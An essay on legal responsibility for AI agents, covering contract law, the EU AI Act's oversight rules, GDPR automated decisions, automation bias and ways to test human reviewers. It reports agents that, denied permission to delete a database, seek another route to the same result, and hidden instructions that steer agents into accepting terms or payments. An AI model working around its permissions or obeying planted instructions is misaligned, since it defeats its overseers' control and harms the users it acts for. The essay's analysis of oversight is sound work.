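Suppose the bakery's agent orders the flour, nobody notices the substitution clause, and a customer with a nut allergy falls ill. The supplier will refer to the contract, the bakery will blame its software vendor, and the vendor will blame the employee who approved the order. Different rules govern each dispute, and the oldest come from contract law.

### The duty to read

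Under the *duty to read*, the terms of a contract bind whoever signs it, even if they never read them. The name is a little misleading, since nobody is punished for not reading. In a well-known English case of 1934, a café owner named L'Estrange bought a cigarette machine that didn't work properly. The small print on the order form she had signed excluded any warranty, so she lost her case, though one of the judges said he regretted the result.

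The main argument for the rule is that other people have to be able to rely on a signature. A seller can't tell whether a customer has read the form. If customers could escape a contract by saying they hadn't read it, every contract would be open to doubt, and the least careful people would find it easiest to get out. The rule also gives people a reason to read when a lot is at stake.

That second reason is weak when reading isn't likely to be worth the time, as with most online contracts. A rule that assumes people read also rewards companies for burying bad terms. Courts and legislators have therefore made exceptions. American courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. An influential restatement of American contract law also excludes a term from a standard form if the company had reason to believe the customer would have refused the deal had they known about it. Since 1993, EU law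 has freed consumers from unfair standard terms. A bakery buying flour gets much less of this protection because it is a business.

### When an agent accepts the terms

A bakery probably can't escape a contract just because its software accepted it. A 1999 model law, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows automated systems to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. Its drafters were thinking of much simpler software than today's agents.

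The argument about reliance applies well to agents, because a supplier often can't tell whether a person or an agent clicked "accept", and the buyer chose the agent. The argument about incentives applies in a different form. The duty to read won't make the bakery's owner read 20,000 words, but it may lead the owner to choose a better agent or ask it about substitutions. Software can now search a contract for very little money, so it is more reasonable than it used to be to expect a buyer to have a contract checked.

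Another old rule could make the buyer's position worse. The law often treats an employer as knowing whatever a human agent learns while doing the job. If a court applied this to software, the bakery would "know" about the substitution clause because its agent had processed it, and could hardly call the term a surprise. That seems unfair, because a human buyer for a nut-free bakery who read the clause would normally mention it, whereas an AI agent can process it without reporting it.

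The case for binding the buyer fails if the seller manipulated the agent. The duty to read has long had an exception for fraud and misrepresentation. A hotel that hides an instruction telling the agent to accept its non-refundable rate has no good claim to hold the buyer to that rate.

Contract terms also don't settle what the bakery owes its sick customer, who never agreed to them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal heard a claim against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a customer that they could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline replied that the correct rule was on another page of its website, but the tribunal held it responsible for the whole site and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part against another. This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies to agents. A business that lets software act on documents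 should be responsible to outsiders for the result.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight before anything goes wrong, but only for *high-risk* systems. These include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring, and some that form part of regulated products. An agent that sorts job applications is normally high-risk, but one that buys flour isn't.

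The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
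- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in late 2025, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards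 bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the requirement about automation bias is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it applies to providers, while the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, controls many causes of the bias, such as workload. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may just issue a notice about the bias, which would do little to prevent inattention. In the experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues, fewer than one person in ten noticed an attack when a notice at the start was the only protection.

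Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" should oblige companies to check that their measures work. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement by experiment may be the best method, but they expect lawmakers to be reluctant to require something so expensive.

Proving a failure afterwards is harder. One bad decision rarely shows automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake unaided. People may also disagree about which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that treats a hiring result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If an employer interviews four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 75%, yet the employer might reasonably consider the process fair, since interviewing one more woman would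 have made the rates equal.

### When a click isn't a human decision

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. So an organisation needs to know how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

Suppose a chain of bakeries receives 300 job applications totalling 150,000 words. An agent marks each application green, amber or red. A manager reads the green ones and rejects all the red ones with a single click. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, considers a similar case and concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the rejections, so they count as solely automated. The same hiring process can therefore include real human decisions about only some applicants.

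*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, calls for reviewers to have enough time, the authority to overrule the system and the confidence to use that authority. It also cites European guidelines under which reviewers should consider all the data relevant to the decision. That would take about two minutes of reading per applicant and 10.5 hours for all 300, so the chain would have to pay for more than a full day's reading or accept that some of its decisions are automated. If an agent gathered 150,000 words about a single applicant, nobody could realistically meet this standard without first deciding which of them were relevant.

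Formal authority to overrule an automated decision isn't enough either. In a case about credit scores, the EU's highest court looked at whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

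Regulators mostly want evidence that reviewers looked at a system's output. A Data Protection Report article, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), summarises the British regulator's early advice that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. In its audit guide *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and log overrides with the reasons, but it lists testing reviewers with deliberately misleading information only as an option. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests planting errors, and having reviewers make some decisions without the algorithm, but says its guidance is not a checklist. So Article 22, like Article 14, doesn't require proof that reviewers catch errors.

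A log of overrides can't supply that proof, because a reviewer who overrides decisions at random can have the same override rate as a perfect one. Someone would have to check the reasons in the log and a sample of the decisions the reviewer let stand.

### The person who absorbs the blame

Such a reviewer is what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The reviewer has little control over the automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

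In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. American investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch automation. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver deserved some of the blame, but Uber was in a much better position to plan for a well-known human weakness.

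Agents can put users in the same position. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" (quoted by Passi and Singh) because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions. Yet Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. If a hidden instruction leads to a payment and the user clicks "yes", the payment will be recorded as authorised, and there may be no record that the user had no practical way of finding the instruction.

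Fear of blame can also make review worse. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories. A handbook warned them that the system recorded every change. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that advisers rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* adds that heavy workloads and poor training often kept them from intervening. If advisers have to justify their decisions only when they disagree with the algorithm, it is safer for them to agree.

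### An owner for every agent

Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, wants to stop relying on people to approve each action. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* describes his alternative, "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so a log records that an agent acted on Brandwine's behalf, rather than that he acted himself. Whoever deployed the agent has to answer for any outage it causes, even one that comes from a script the agent wrote itself.

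This is honest, because nobody reading the log would conclude from it that Eric checked the script. It also makes the owner responsible for deciding whether to deploy the agent and with what permissions, which a person can think about properly. But the owner may not be able to foresee what the agent will do. Brandwine describes agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, fixate on deleting and recreating it. If the agent lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to get the same result. Amazon therefore also bans some destructive actions outright and caps each agent's privileges.

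An incident at Amazon shows how hard it can be to pick the right owner. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, an engineer followed advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company lost orders. The engineer, the person who deployed the agent and whoever had let the wiki go out of date all contributed. A rule that holds the agent's owner responsible would identify only one of them.

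In response, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers. The blog Last Week in AWS had already criticised a similar plan after an earlier incident, in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. It accused Amazon of blaming its engineers to protect its AI tool, and noted that the extra reviews would need the kind of people the company had been laying off. Naming an owner who lacks the time or power to fix the problem creates another moral crumple zone.

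### Duties that someone can test

Placing duties on builders and deployers addresses that problem more directly, because they control the display, the permissions and the workload. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene, and set clear procedures for reporting failures. But a company can easily claim to have met such duties, since "adequate time" could mean thirty seconds or thirty minutes.

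The duties would be more precise if they were based on measured catch rates. An organisation could then count human review as a safeguard only after showing that its reviewers, in ordinary working conditions, stop harmful cases clearly more often than harmless ones. Green's demand for evidence supports a rule like this, as does the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece arguing that the law should require a demonstrated ability to override a system, not just the presence of a reviewer.

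Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish fairly good review from poor review. If reviewers catch 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 46% to 72%; if they catch 10, it is about 11% to 33%. The organisation must also count how many harmless cases its reviewers stop.

There are serious objections. A company could plant easy errors, so someone independent should choose them. Reviewers who feel watched may become reluctant to question the system, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns. Some decisions, as in the hiring example, have no agreed right answer. Someone who asks an agent to book a holiday can't run a trial on themselves, so the builder of a consumer product would have to test a group of typical users, much as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers.

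The rule also needs a consequence for failing. An organisation whose reviewers catch almost nothing could still use the agent, but it would have to show that the agent is safe by other means, such as fixed limits or machine checks. If the agent makes decisions about people, the organisation would have to treat those decisions as automated and give those people the rights that apply to automated decisions.

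### Whether a nominal reviewer is better than none

Some people will still want to keep a reviewer who reads almost nothing. That person may catch an occasional error at little cost. The public also gets someone who can answer questions, and rejected applicants get someone to appeal to.

The first benefit is easy to lose. Let *c* be the share of harmful cases that the reviewer stops, and suppose that having a reviewer makes everyone else less careful, so that harmful cases increase by a proportion *x*. The reviewer reduces the harm that gets through only if

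(1 + *x*)(1 − *c*) < 1, which means *x* < *c* / (1 − *c*).

At the 2.7% catch rate of an overseer who has half an hour for a 150,000-word record, a 2.8% increase in harmful cases cancels the benefit. At a 54% catch rate, harmful cases would have to more than double to cancel it. Nobody has measured this increase for AI agents, but a company doesn't have to become much more careless for a nominal reviewer to do more harm than good.

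A named owner can answer for an agent's work without pretending that anyone has read the material. The owner can explain why the company used the agent, hand over its records and compensate people it has harmed. It also helps to have someone who can stop the agent, as long as nobody treats that person's approval as a check of the material.

A reviewer in name only may even deprive people of a route of appeal. British law gives people safeguards when a significant decision about them is solely automated, which the ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), defines as having no meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, these include the right to ask for a human review, which can't be tokenistic. If the chain of bakeries wrongly records its manager's click as meaningful involvement, rejected applicants may never learn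 that they had this right. The right matters more now that Britain has relaxed its rules. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that the law has moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

An appeal can also lead to a much better review than a click of approval beforehand. An applicant who writes that the agent overlooked three years of experience tells the reviewer what to look for, and the reviewer has 500 words to read instead of 150,000. But this helps only people who suspect a mistake, and only when someone can still correct it. An appeal can get a rejected applicant an interview, but it can't help a customer who has already eaten the bread.
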